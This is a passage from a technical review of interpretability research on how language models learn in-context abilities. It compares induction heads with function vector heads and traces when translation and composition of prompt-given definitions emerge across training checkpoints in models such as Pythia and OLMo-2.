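The overlap also does not fully explain the earlier results. One percent of the heads in Llama-3-8B is about ten heads. If the overlap was similar to that in the 12 models, only one or two of the ten would have been top FV heads, which seems too few to explain a loss of 32 percentage points.

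The choice of tasks may explain more of the disagreement. Crosbie and Shutova tested classification, in which the model can copy the answer from the prompt, whereas 32 of the 45 tasks that Yin and Steinhardt list are abstractive, meaning that the answer does not appear in the prompt.

### Later tests of the result

The closest replication so far supports the main finding. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* repeated the ablations with exclusion on three models at the three-billion-parameter scale. One was an ordinary transformer, one grew during training by duplicating its own layers, and one applied the same block of layers twice. In all three, removing FV heads reduced few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did.

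However, removing larger numbers of induction heads did more damage in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. How much a model relies on induction heads therefore depends partly on architecture and training, as well as size.

Removing a group of heads can also have little effect because larger, opposing effects within the group cancel out. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied candidate FV heads in three Pythia models, which had to infer a hidden rule from four labelled pairs of digits. Some heads supported the correct label, while others, which Wang calls cancellers, suppressed it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. On one of the two rule tasks, removing the supporting heads from Pythia-410M lowered the correct label's advantage by 0.25 nats, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left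 it almost unchanged.

The models did little better than chance at these tasks, so the results may not carry over to easier ones. But they suggest caution about the induction heads. The FV score ranks heads by how much they help the correct answer, so cancellers should seldom reach the top. The induction score measures only attention, so a group of induction heads could include some that help and others that hinder. Removing the whole group might then do no more harm than removing random heads, even though some of its heads help.

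Other studies found few-shot abilities that FV heads do not fully explain. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined addition problems whose answers were all one too high. The heads that conveyed the "add one" rule formed a circuit much like an induction circuit, but none were FV heads.

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tried to transfer a task by copying a model's whole internal state at the last token of a few-shot prompt into a prompt without examples. Transfer improved with more examples for 12 of 14 simple tasks. For two counting tasks, it recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy even after 32 examples, although the models themselves had improved as examples were added.

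Researchers also disagree somewhat about what counts as induction. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* notes that another group calls FV heads "symbolic induction heads" because that group finds that they perform induction over abstract variables. On that definition, the experiments with exclusion show that few-shot word tasks depend little on literal induction, but they don't establish whether those tasks depend on a more abstract kind.

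### When the heads appear in training

Yin and Steinhardt tracked how the heads develop across eight checkpoints from each of the seven Pythia models. The average score of the top induction heads rose sharply at about step 1,000 of 143,000 (2 billion tokens), then levelled off or fell slightly. The average score of the top FV heads began to rise at about step 16,000 (34 billion tokens) and kept rising gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time as the induction scores but, like the FV scores, kept improving.

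Eight checkpoints can establish this order, but they give only rough dates. At least one checkpoint must come before step 1,000 to show that the induction scores rose. If the other seven were spaced by equal ratios from step 1,000 to step 143,000, each would come

143^(1/6) ≈ 2.3

times as late as the one before. A rise first seen at step 16,000 could then have begun just after step 7,000. With any other spacing, at least one gap would be wider. The replication with grown and looped models also found that FV heads appeared later, but its checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart and missed the first formation of induction heads.

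The two scores also measure different things, a problem that more checkpoints would not solve. The induction score measures where a head attends, while the FV score measures how a head's output affects the answer. A head's attention pattern and its effect on the answer can develop at different times. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) found previous-token heads in Pythia that had the right attention pattern at step 512 but did not yet serve their later function. In OLMo, it found the opposite order for heads that attend to the start of the text.

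The FV score also depends on what the rest of the model can do. If a model hasn't yet learned that Paris is the capital of France, a head can't make it answer "Paris", even if the head's output clearly indicates that the answer should be a capital. Some of the gap between steps 1,000 and 16,000 may therefore be the time the model needed to learn the facts, or to learn to use the heads' output. Researchers could examine this by computing FV scores only on questions that the early checkpoint can answer in some other form, such as an ordinary sentence about France.

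### From induction heads to function vector heads

Earlier in training, many of the heads that ended up with high FV scores had induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their FV scores rose. The heads that ended up as the strongest induction heads had low FV scores throughout.

Yin and Steinhardt call this transition one-way because they saw heads go from induction to the FV mechanism but none go the other way. Many induction heads remain induction heads, and some FV heads did not start as induction heads, since they never had a high induction score.

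Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures about how induction heads and FV heads are related. The first is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. A head would first learn to match and copy, and training would later turn it into an FV head because that mechanism works better for few-shot tasks. This would explain the histories of the individual heads, and also why removing the remaining induction heads from a finished model does little harm. It doesn't explain the FV heads that never had high induction scores.

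The direction of the change is limited evidence for this conjecture, because almost any property that appears late would show a similar one-way pattern. FV scores were low everywhere until about step 16,000, by which time the average induction score had levelled off. For the opposite change to occur, a head would have had to gain a high FV score and then turn to induction when induction was no longer increasing overall. The large number of FV heads that came from the minority of heads with high induction scores is stronger evidence, although this could also happen if both mechanisms suit heads in similar positions.

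Researchers can trace the grown model's copied heads back to their ancestors. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* found that ten of the twelve strongest induction heads came from two heads in one early layer, while six of the twelve strongest FV heads came from two heads in the next layer. The two groups therefore had different main ancestors, though those of the FV heads may also have done some induction early on.

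The second conjecture is that FV heads combine induction with another mechanism. A head that seems to switch mechanisms may do both jobs, and its induction score may fall because its attention now serves several purposes. This would explain why the scores are correlated. Yin and Steinhardt object that removing FV heads without strong induction scores still greatly reduces few-shot accuracy, which should not happen if the useful heads are the ones that combine both mechanisms.

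But the exclusion rule keeps only the top 2% of heads by induction score out of the FV group. An FV head with a higher induction score than 93% of the others would still be in the group that was removed, and it might well do some induction. A stricter cut-off, such as excluding the top 20% by induction score, would test the conjecture better.

The two conjectures lead to different predictions about a model that never forms strong induction heads. If FV heads have to start as induction heads, they should form late or not at all in such a model. Researchers can test this by making copying less useful during training.

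### What the early rise in accuracy implies

Average few-shot accuracy began to rise roughly 15,000 steps before function vector (FV) scores did. Either the first successes did not depend on FV heads, or some heads were already conveying the task, but too weakly to raise the average FV score noticeably.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads produced the first gains and FV heads the later ones. That is plausible, but they observed only that the scores and accuracy rose together. They ablated heads only in finished models, so their results don't show which heads the models relied on at step 1,000. Removing each kind of head at the early checkpoints would show whether induction heads mattered more then.

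Averaging over tasks makes the early rise even harder to interpret. Yin and Steinhardt list sorting news stories into four topics as an abstractive task, but if the ten examples are drawn at random from equally common topics, the right label appears among them with probability 1 − (3/4)¹⁰, or about 94%. A model that had only learned to repeat one of the labels would get about a quarter of the answers right on this task, but repeating an answer from the examples would not help it name the capital of France.

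The average curve therefore can't show whether accuracy on country–capital prompts starts to rise near step 1,000, near step 16,000 or somewhere between. If it rose only once FV heads had formed, while accuracy on copying tasks rose with the induction heads, the lag would be consistent with the two kinds of head working together, with FV heads supplying a missing part. It would also be consistent with FV heads working without any help from induction heads, in which case the ability was wrongly credited to induction heads. If accuracy on country–capital prompts also rose at step 1,000, there would be little lag to explain, and the late growth of FV heads would instead change how the model performs a task it could already partly do.

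## Word translation

Few-shot translation falls between copying a label and naming a capital, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer but does contain a word with the same meaning. An induction head could help if it can copy that meaning instead of the word itself.

For many words, a head that copies one token at a time can't produce the translation. A model may split the French "pommes de terre" into four tokens, such as "p", "ommes", "de" and "terre", and the English "potatoes" into two, "pot" and "atoes". An ordinary induction head attends to the token it is about to copy, which here is "p". But a token's vector can only contain information about the text up to that token, so the vector at "p" can't identify the word that has begun. The whole meaning is available only at "terre". The head also can't predict the second English token, because after "pot" it would look for an earlier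 "pot", and there isn't one.

### Token and concept induction heads

Feucht, Todd and colleagues argue in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models also have concept induction heads, which attend to the end of a word and copy its meaning. They looked for these heads with a form of activation patching:

1. They gave the model a string of random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing" (split into "w", "ax" and "wing"), then the same random tokens again and "w".
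2. They made a second prompt with different tokens throughout the first half, so that it contained nothing to copy.
3. They took one head's output at the last random token before the final "w" in the first prompt and put it in the same place in the second.
4. They measured how much this raised the probability of "ax", the token after "w".

The concept-copying score is the average rise over 1,024 names and other multi-token expressions:

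concept-copying score = average of [*P*(second token of the word with the head's output replaced) − *P*(second token of the word)].

For the token-copying score, they used random tokens in place of the word and measured the very next token:

token-copying score = average of [*P*(next random token with the head's output replaced) − *P*(next random token)].

A head that makes "ax" more likely before the model has reached "w" probably carries information about the whole word. When Feucht and colleagues tried this with random tokens, the largest effects on the second token were at least three times smaller, which suggests that the head isn't just copying several tokens at once regardless of what they are. The scores are better for ranking heads than for measuring their contribution, since even the top concept head in Llama-2-7B raised the probability by only 0.0011.

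The heads' attention fits this interpretation. When Llama-2-7B is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attend to "window" and the concept heads to "ane". A few heads do both. A follow-up on the same model, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025), used the concept heads' weights to transform the model's internal states. Sums such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing were correct 80% of the time with the transformed states, compared with 47% with the untransformed ones.

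### Removing each kind of head

To find out what the two kinds of head do, Feucht and colleagues gave models lists of ten numbered words. In one example, a French list ends with "saumons", a second list translates the first nine words into English, and after "10." the model has to produce "salmon". They used five languages and made similar lists for synonyms, antonyms and capital letters. In two other tests, the second list repeated the first, which contained either English words or random tokens. Each test had 1,024 prompts, and they scored only the first token of each answer.

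The numbering lets a head find "saumons" by matching "10." with the earlier "10.", as in ordinary induction. The test therefore mainly measures what the head copies once it has found the right place.

They then ablated the heads with the highest token-copying or concept-copying scores. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

| Task | Concept induction heads removed | Token induction heads removed |
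|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Accuracy falls | Largely unaffected |
| Copying random tokens | Largely unaffected | Fails |
| Copying English words | Largely unaffected | Largely unaffected |

Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. A difference in difficulty can't explain both results. The first column alone could mean that translation is more fragile and gets worse whenever a model loses some heads, but losing the token heads hurt the copying of random tokens more than it hurt translation.

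The pattern also counts against a simple task-demands explanation, since the model could still translate without its token induction heads. It would be a mistake to credit translation in this model to those heads.

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can do so either token by token or by meaning. Copying by meaning is less exact. Without its 32 strongest token heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated word for word, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent single line.

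The separation is weaker in Pythia-6.9B, where removing the token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues had no good explanation for this, but they suggest that the two kinds of induction may not have fully separated yet, because Pythia trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens and the other three models on at least 2 trillion. If so, translation might depend on token induction only early in training. Repeating the ablations on an OLMo-2-7B checkpoint at about 0.3 trillion tokens would help test this, since Pythia differs from the other models in more than the length of its training.

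The separation is also weaker for short words. Removing the concept heads from Llama-2-7B harmed translation less when the French word was a single token than when it had two or three. The end of a one-token word is also the next token, so both kinds of head attend to the same place, and token heads may help translate it. That could be why the translating head that Olsson and colleagues found had such a high prefix-matching score.

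### Separate heads for meaning and language

When a model translates a word, the meaning and the output language seem to come largely from different heads. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of concept heads from a prompt for translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and patched them into a prompt for translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2-7B could then produce the Chinese word for "child". When they instead patched the outputs of function vector (FV) heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model kept the meaning but answered in English. This did not work for every pair of languages, since FV heads from the Spanish–Italian prompt failed to turn the Chinese answers into Italian.

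Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, found a similar division for whole sentences. They corrupted the examples in a prompt with either correct translations in the wrong languages or unrelated sentences in the right one, then looked for heads that could correct each kind of error. In Gemma-3-12B, a little under a quarter of the top 5% of heads for language were also in the top 5% for meaning (an overlap score of 0.13). When they added the average outputs of about 1% of the heads from each group, the model translated without examples or instructions about as well as it did with instructions.

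Translation therefore seems to combine concept heads with FV heads, rather than token induction heads with something else. Ablating either the concept heads or the FV heads damages translation. Yin and Steinhardt found that FV scores in Pythia rise long after induction scores, so translation could lag behind copying even if concept heads formed early. However, the two groups overlap, since the strongest concept head in both Llama models is also the strongest FV head.

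### When translation develops

Feucht and colleagues also computed both copying scores at earlier checkpoints. Some of the strongest concept heads in OLMo-2-7B had high token-copying scores before they became concept heads. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. They plotted only the four strongest heads of each kind, so the plots show that a head can change roles but not how often this happens.

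Some FV heads have a similar history, so copying may help a model learn both abilities even if the finished model no longer needs token heads for them. Testing this would require discouraging copying during training, as *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* does.

Head scores also don't show when a model learns to translate. *Copy First, Translate Later* (Körner, Matveev and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages and saving 200 checkpoints, one every 185 million tokens. Each prompt gave five words with their translations, then a new word to translate. An answer counted as correct only if the whole word matched an accepted translation.

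By 9.5 billion training tokens, the model could repeat 94% of words when the examples showed repetition. When the examples showed translation, it often copied anyway. When this copying peaked, more than half of its answers were wrong copies of the source word or of a word from the examples. At about 11 billion tokens, it first translated words that share no tokens with their translations.

The model learned to translate other words earlier, starting with those that are identical in both languages, such as "ala", which means "wing" in Spanish and Italian. Words that share only some tokens came next. Shared tokens could also cause errors. When asked for the French for "irrtümlich" (German for "mistaken"), the model copied "irr" and produced "irréparable".

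*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) reports the same preference for copying in early checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages. The model could reliably copy English words by its second checkpoint.

The model from the smaller training run may have been able to translate earlier than its answers suggested, but with copying overriding translation. Competition from copying would then be a task demand. To weaken copying, Körner, Matveev and colleagues halved the weights in the first three layers that did most to promote it. The model then copied source words less often, but its translation accuracy changed by less than 4 percentage points, mostly on words for which copying was correct. This suggests that copying source words had not been hiding many correct translations, although the model still copied words from the examples, which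 could have hidden some.

They also combined layers from different checkpoints, a coarse version of the patching test for composition. They kept the first ten and last eight layers of the finished model and took the six middle layers from earlier checkpoints. With middle layers from about halfway through training, the combined model reached 90% of the final accuracy. Unmodified checkpoints did worse, by up to 30% of the final accuracy. The middle layers were therefore nearly ready before the surrounding layers could make full use of them.

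Putting only the finished middle layers into earlier checkpoints did not help, whereas every combination that included the finished bottom layers did. This favours composition, with the bottom layers among the last parts to develop. But those layers contain many components, so swapping them all together can't show which one was missing. One possibility is heads that link source-language words to target-language words. *Token Alignment Heads* reports that such heads multiply rapidly during pretraining, then stabilize, and that some later disappear.

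### Restarting and continuing a sequence

Even within a single answer, a model may learn to predict one token long before another. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, first studied this with sequences of vectors instead of text. Each sequence has its own rule *U*, a rotation or reflection in five dimensions, which gives every vector from the one before:

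**x**ᵢ₊₁ = *U***x**ᵢ.

The prompt interleaves pieces of several sequences, with a label before each piece. The labels are reassigned in every prompt, so the model has to learn from context which label belongs to which sequence.

A two-dimensional example shows why predicting the first vector after a label differs from predicting the second. Suppose sequence A makes a quarter turn at each step and stopped at (1, 0), while sequence B makes a half turn and stopped at (2, 0). After the label for A, the next vector should be (0, 1), but the model needs the label to predict this. Once (0, 1) has appeared, the model can identify A as the resumed sequence without the label, because B would have moved to (−2, 0). It can then apply A's rule again to get (−1, 0).

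A transformer with 2.4 million parameters learned to continue a resumed sequence much earlier than it learned to restart one from its label. Its ability to restart a sequence improved suddenly, after about 15 million training examples with one earlier sequence in the prompt and about 25 million with five. The label contains enough information for both predictions, so a model with a single recall mechanism should have learned them at the same time.

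Daniels and colleagues gave the model the wrong label to check what information it used for its predictions. Its first prediction became worse at the stage of training when it would normally have improved, but its later predictions hardly changed. They also arranged two sequences to resume with the same vector, so that only the label could distinguish them. The model's error on the second vector was then close to 1, compared with about 0.01 normally. It had the label but did not use it well enough to continue the sequence. Late in training, however, an unfamiliar label began to disrupt the later predictions too.

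They next used edge pruning, which removes as many connections between a model's components as possible while keeping a chosen prediction accurate. They did this once for the first vector after the label and once for the second:

| Connections kept | Number | Error on the first vector | Error on the second vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32,936 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Circuit for the first vector | 200 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
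| Circuit for the second vector | 40 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

The two circuits had no connections in common. Unrelated circuits of these sizes would share about 200 × 40/32,936, or 0.24 connections, so zero overlap is expected if the circuits are separate. However, pruning finds one set of connections that is good enough, and a second attempt at the same prediction might find another. Pruning twice for the same vector and comparing the results would be a useful control. The errors are stronger evidence that the circuits are separate, because each circuit makes its own prediction fairly well and the other one badly. Daniels and colleagues ran this analysis on a model from an earlier training run, with only one arrangement of sequences.

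These experiments favour mistaken attribution as the explanation for the toy task. The model learns restarting and continuing at different times and mostly does them in different ways, even though they look like two steps of one ability.

### Starting and continuing a translation in OLMo-2

Daniels and colleagues then looked for the same gap in checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. They translated 100 English sentences into Spanish with Google Translate. Each prompt had two example pairs, with "X:" before the Spanish and "Y:" before the English, followed by a third Spanish sentence and another "Y:". They describe the task as English to Spanish, but their printed prompts run from Spanish to English. For "Hicieron acusaciones sobre la plataforma", the model had to start with "They" and continue with "made".

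Accuracy on the first token jumped at about 50,000 training steps, or about 210 billion tokens by Gao and Gao's conversion for this model. Accuracy on the second token was higher than on the first before the jump and improved more gradually. Each point on these curves comes from 100 sentences, so an accuracy of 50% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

The gap disappeared when Daniels and colleagues replaced "X:" and "Y:" with "Spanish:" and "English:", because the model became much better at the first token. Earlier checkpoints could evidently begin a translation, but they could not work out from two examples with arbitrary labels that a translation was needed. In another test, the researchers changed only the last label to "Z:", which had not appeared in the examples. Accuracy on the second token stayed about the same, while accuracy on the first fluctuated widely from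 one checkpoint to the next.

Early in training, the model may predict the second token well partly because it knows ordinary English. After "They", it can often guess a likely verb without translating anything. Pairing each English beginning with an unrelated Spanish sentence would show how much the source sentence contributes. The gap closed in the experiment that named the languages, so it cannot be mainly because a translation can begin in several ways.

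Either task demands or composition could explain this result. The language names make the task easier, and the model succeeds on the first token earlier in training, as the task-demands explanation predicts. But the word "English" also gives the model information it would otherwise have to infer from the examples, much as patching supplies the output of a missing component. If the heads that make this inference formed at around 50,000 steps, composition would explain the lag.

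Such heads are plausible, since *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found some heads that attend to language names and colons and others that attend to the words being translated. Daniels and colleagues did not examine the heads in OLMo-2. One could patch the FV heads' outputs from a checkpoint after the jump into one before it. If the earlier model then started its translations correctly with "X:" and "Y:", it had lacked only the information about the task.

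### Whether translation has a single onset

These experiments make it hard to say when translation appears in training, even for one model. OLMo-2 7B could start a translation before 50,000 steps if the prompt named the languages, but not reliably if it had to infer the task. In the nine-language model, the timing depends on whether the two words share tokens. The measured lag between copying and translation could therefore range from almost none, in a study that used only "English:" prompts and similar words, to a long one, in a study that used arbitrary labels and unrelated words.

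Scoring only the first token can also credit a wrong translation because, as *When Meanings Meet* points out, words such as "organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token. The vocabulary-list test has this weakness. It also measures only how well a model starts a translation, whereas the concept-copying score concerns the second token of a word. If the two measures rose at different checkpoints, that might reflect the difference between starting a word and continuing it rather than a delay between the formation of the heads and their use.

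The size of the lag also depends on how much success counts as an onset. Körner, Matveev and colleagues' model repeated 94% of words by 9.5 billion tokens and first translated words with no shared tokens only about 1.5 billion tokens later. But at the end of training, after 37 billion tokens, it translated only 32% of all words correctly, so translation would have no onset in this model if it had to reach the same 94% as repetition. The model also lost many of the translations it had learned, since it had translated 58% of the word pairs correctly at one or more checkpoints.

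## Combining two definitions given in the prompt

A model that fails to translate a word may simply not know it. Made-up words avoid this problem because all the information the model needs is in the prompt. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, used them to build a task in which a model that copies the nearest example gives a different answer from one that applies the definitions. With one line of each kind, a prompt looks like this:

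```
small berb = berb-ek
big crood = crood-an
many pliv = pliv-dor
one glon = glon-lu
big one lask = lask-an-lu
big many doot = doot-an-dor
small one kraix = kraix-ek-lu
small many glev =
```

"Small" adds "-ek" and "many" adds "-dor", so the correct answer is "glev-ek-dor". The prompt never shows "small many" together. The closest example, "small one", has the right first ending but the wrong second one, so a model that copies both endings from that example answers "glev-ek-lu". The full prompts have two lines of each kind in random order, and the words and endings change from prompt to prompt.

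An induction head would encourage this mistake, because every earlier "-ek" is followed by either "-lu" or the end of the line.

### Control, preference and construction

Yang and colleagues separate three questions that a single accuracy score combines: which part of the prompt the answer depends on (control), which of the possible forms the model assigns a higher probability (preference), and whether the model can write the correct form without being given it as an option (construction).

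They measure preference with the copy probability:

P(copy) = *p*(copied) / (*p*(copied) + *p*(correct)).

At 0.5, the two forms are equally likely. A separate four-choice test adds "glev-an-dor" and "glev-an-lu", so chance is 25%.

To measure control, they start from the margin *m*, the log-probability of the correct form minus that of the copied form. They then block part of the prompt, so that the model cannot attend to it, and see how much *m* changes. Blocking the closest example's second ending ("-lu") usually raises *m*, and blocking the requested value ("many") lowers it. The blocking measure compares the two effects:

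*D* = |change in *m* with the closest ending blocked| − |change in *m* with the requested value blocked|.

In Qwen3-8B, the first change was 0.87 nats and the second was 10.41, so *D* was −9.54 and the requested value had far more control. In Pythia-2.8B, *D* was about +2, and blocking the closest ending moved *m* from −2.1 to +2.6, which made the correct form the more likely one.

Six of the 17 models that Yang and colleagues tested clearly preferred the copied form, three were close to even, and eight preferred the correct one. The first six wrote the correct form on at most 5% of prompts, and the last eight wrote it on 30% to 93%.

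### The sequence in OLMo-2-7B

Yang and colleagues dated each step in OLMo-2-7B, mostly by fitting a smooth curve to the scores at its checkpoints:

| Behaviour | Criterion | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starts the answer with the new word ("glev") | Over 85% | 11 billion |
| Gives the right first ending when asked for it alone | 70% | 76 billion |
| Writes a combination that the prompt shows on another word | 50% | 224 billion |
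| Gives the right second ending when asked for it alone | 70% | 338 billion |
| Depends more on the requested value than on the closest ending | *D* below 0 | Between 336 and 630 billion |
| Ranks the correct form first of four | Over 25% | 1,464 billion |
| Writes the correct form | 15% | 3,586 billion |

On new prompts, the change of control occurred in the same interval, and accuracy rose at about 1,790 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues place the formation of induction heads within roughly the first 3 billion tokens of training, so the lag is very long. Gao and Gao found class-keyed retrieval in the same model by 630 billion tokens, which is also well before accuracy rose on this task.

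Most of the parts were in place early, but the second ending is a borderline case. The copied and correct forms differ only in that ending, and the model learned to supply it at about the time that control changed. The two changes may be the same development measured by different tests. Accuracy did not rise above chance until about a trillion tokens later.

The four-choice test may explain some of this delay. By 630 billion tokens, the average copy probability was below 0.5, but the correct form still ranked first on fewer than a quarter of prompts, so one of the other two forms must often have ranked above it. "Glev-an-dor" is a likely candidate because it copies both endings of the "big many" example. The model may have stopped favouring one example's endings while still favouring another's.

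The ability to construct the correct form appeared even later, and copying explains little of that delay. The released OLMo-2-7B, which had some further training, ranked the correct form first on 69% of prompts but wrote it on only 30%. It wrote the copied form on 4% and wrote just one ending and stopped on 63%.

Choosing an answer and producing one also make different demands in other tasks. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) tested models on number patterns and on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The models did better when they only had to rank given answers, and this advantage was larger for smaller and less trained models. The last two trillion tokens of the lag in OLMo-2-7B may therefore reflect the difficulty of writing out a whole form more than that of combining the definitions.

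### The same rule with different symbols

The lag disappeared when Yang and colleagues replaced the word endings with two-character symbols in a "codebook". OLMo-2-7B then ranked the correct unseen combination first more often than chance by about 143 billion training tokens, a tenth of the number it needed with word endings. It reached the 15% criterion for writing the unseen combination at about 131 billion tokens. It met the criterion for writing combinations shown in the prompt later, at about 815 billion tokens, but that criterion was stricter, at 50%.

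This closely resembles Piaget's décalage, since the rule is the same and only the material differs. It also rules out one form of the composition explanation, because any general component the model needed for combining two definitions must have been working long before the model succeeded with word endings. The model could still need a later component specifically for word endings.

Tokenization seems to be one source of difficulty. Yang and colleagues made another version from real noun endings in Southern Quechua. When each ending was a separate token, four Qwen models ranked the correct form first on 83% to 100% of prompts. In standard spelling, where the tokenizer often merges the end of the noun with the first ending, the two best models fell to 31% and 42%, and the other eight models tested fell to 10% or less. The rule had not changed, so the added difficulty is a task demand.

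There is also some evidence for a part that develops later. In OLMo-2-7B, the heads that most directly support the correct ending contributed almost nothing until 336 billion tokens, then 0.30 nats at 630 billion. But when Yang and colleagues swapped the prompts used to choose the heads with those used to measure them, these heads overtook the copy-favouring ones at 1.68 trillion tokens instead of 630 billion. Patching the heads' outputs into a checkpoint from before 336 billion tokens would be a better test.

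### Other training runs

Yang and colleagues followed 17 training runs, including this one. Seven ended above chance on the four-choice test. The table gives the first checkpoint past each threshold, so its dates are coarser than those from the fitted curves.

| Training run | *D* first below 0 | Accuracy first above chance | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 630 billion | 1.7 trillion | Control changes once, then accuracy rises |
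| OLMo-3-7B | 600 billion | 1.3 trillion | The same |
| Comma-v0.1-1T | 545 billion | 818 billion | The same |
| OLMo-2-13B | 336 billion | 2.5 trillion | *D* changes sign three times |
| SmolLM3-3B | 1.9 trillion | 4.1 trillion | The closest ending later regains influence |
| OLMo-7B (0424) | 838 billion | 2.0 trillion | *D* stays near zero until 2.3 trillion |
| Marin-8B | By 2.7 trillion | By 2.7 trillion | Both precede the first public checkpoint |

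Only the first three runs met all six criteria that Yang and colleagues set for the order. Two of them come from the same developer, Ai2, so Comma is the only independent run among the three. In OLMo-7B (0424), the fitted accuracy curve crosses chance at 1.6 trillion tokens, before control has clearly settled.

The other ten runs, including five Pythia runs and OLMo-2-1B, ended below chance. *D* did not become negative and stay negative in any of them. This fits the idea that a model must depend mainly on the requested value before it can do the task, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because *D* and accuracy both depend on how strongly the requested value affects the answer, so they would tend to change together anyway.

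### Less copying or more practice

If copying only hid an ability the model already had, weakening the copying should reveal the correct answer. Something like this happens in indirect object identification, where the correct name is in the prompt. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) found that Pythia-160M chose the correct name over the repeated one on only 32% of prompts at step 2,000, although its general loss was still falling. Some heads were copying the repeated name, and replacing their outputs with averages made the correct name more likely relative to the repeated one.

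The head that later suppresses the repeated name was barely active at that point. When Dahiya and Blondin gave the early checkpoints this head's final weights, the models made 35% to 68% of the improvement they would make by the end of training. This is good evidence for composition, with the suppressing head as the part that develops late.

Weakening copying helped much less in the task with endings, where the model has to build the correct form. Yang and colleagues replaced the outputs of Pythia's 16 strongest induction heads with outputs from other prompts. In an early Pythia-1.4B checkpoint, this raised accuracy on the next ending from 2% to 36% when the model was given the preceding part of the answer. In free generation, however, accuracy rose only from 3% to 7%, and accuracy on combinations that the prompt did show fell from 66% to 26%. The induction heads had been helping the model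 reproduce combinations shown in the prompt while making the wrong answer more likely on new ones.

A training experiment gave a similar result. Yang and colleagues continued training SmolLM2-360M for about a billion tokens while penalizing attention to the closest ending in the ten heads that most favoured the copied form. This attention fell from about 0.3 to below 0.01, but the copied form remained slightly more likely than the correct one, and the model never wrote the correct form. Other heads may have continued to copy, so we can't infer from this experiment what a model without copying would do. However, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports that abstractive abilities appear at about the same time when copying is discouraged throughout pretraining.

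The model did much better in another condition, where 3% of the training text consisted of artificial documents that defined endings and then asked for combinations of them. These documents used different words, endings and templates from the test. After only about 50 million tokens of training, the model's answers depended mainly on the requested value, and it ranked the correct form first on at least half the prompts. By the end of training, it wrote the correct form on 65% to 84% of prompts.

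The training worked about as well when every combination a document asked for already appeared in that document on another word, so the model didn't need to practise unseen combinations. But training on passages that defined a term and later used it was not enough. In SmolLM2-1.7B, those passages left the copy probability near 0.84, while the artificial documents lowered it to 0.006 and raised exact generation to 99%.

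The artificial documents closely resemble the test, and training on them did not reliably improve other tasks that combine instructions, so the model may have learned a fairly narrow routine. Exercises that defined labels or terms and then asked about them improved SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy with made-up labels by 17.6 percentage points on a question-classification dataset, but did not improve its accuracy on the endings. Different kinds of practice evidently improve different ways of using definitions from a prompt.

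Extra training on copying did not consistently improve few-shot performance either. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed repeated strings of random tokens into the training text of models with up to a billion parameters. This strengthened induction-head activity, but at the largest size, the model trained only on natural text did best on short few-shot tasks such as choosing or transforming a word.

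### Training directly on the task

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, which strongly prefers the copied form, directly on correct answers. They had predicted that control would change at least 250 steps before accuracy rose above chance. Instead, accuracy rose above chance at step 10 or 20 and passed 90% by step 50. *D* became negative at step 20, so control changed at the same time as accuracy or after it. The influence of the requested value grew much larger, so the influence of the closest ending did not have to disappear first.

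Fifty steps cover only 1,600 training prompts, so the model probably learned to use components it already had rather than building many new ones. Pythia-1.4B had not learned the task during pretraining, and more ordinary text might not have helped soon. The long lag therefore seems to come from the pretraining data as well as the task. Ordinary text often rewards a model for repeating the nearest pattern and seldom requires it to combine two new definitions.

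However, fine-tuning starts from a trained model, and direct training from scratch can still produce a lag. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) describes a transformer trained only on short programs in which it had to follow a chain such as "w = j, j = k, k = 2" to find the value of "w". Accuracy first rose from 12% to 56% because the model learned to answer with a number from the first or second line. It began to learn to follow the chains only after about step 14,000, and its accuracy eventually exceeded 99.9%. The model kept the earlier shortcut, and the later mechanism overrode it where necessary.

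Here too the order came partly from the data, since the programs tended to put the answer to long chains near the top. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, found a clearer case in small transformers that learned to add four numbers. A person starts with the units, because each column can carry into the next. The models learned the highest digit first and the units last, even when they had to write the units first. The numbers' leading digits help predict the sum's leading digit even without carrying, but one number's units digit doesn't help predict the sum's units digit unless the model also uses the units digits of the other numbers. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the highest digit of each answer with a random one, the models also failed to learn the lower digits.

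## Training language models with less reason to copy

Researchers can also test whether later abilities depend on induction heads by preventing a model from learning one thing, as Zhao and colleagues did with the highest digit. If the abilities depend on the burst in which these heads form, they should appear late or not at all in a model that never goes through that burst.

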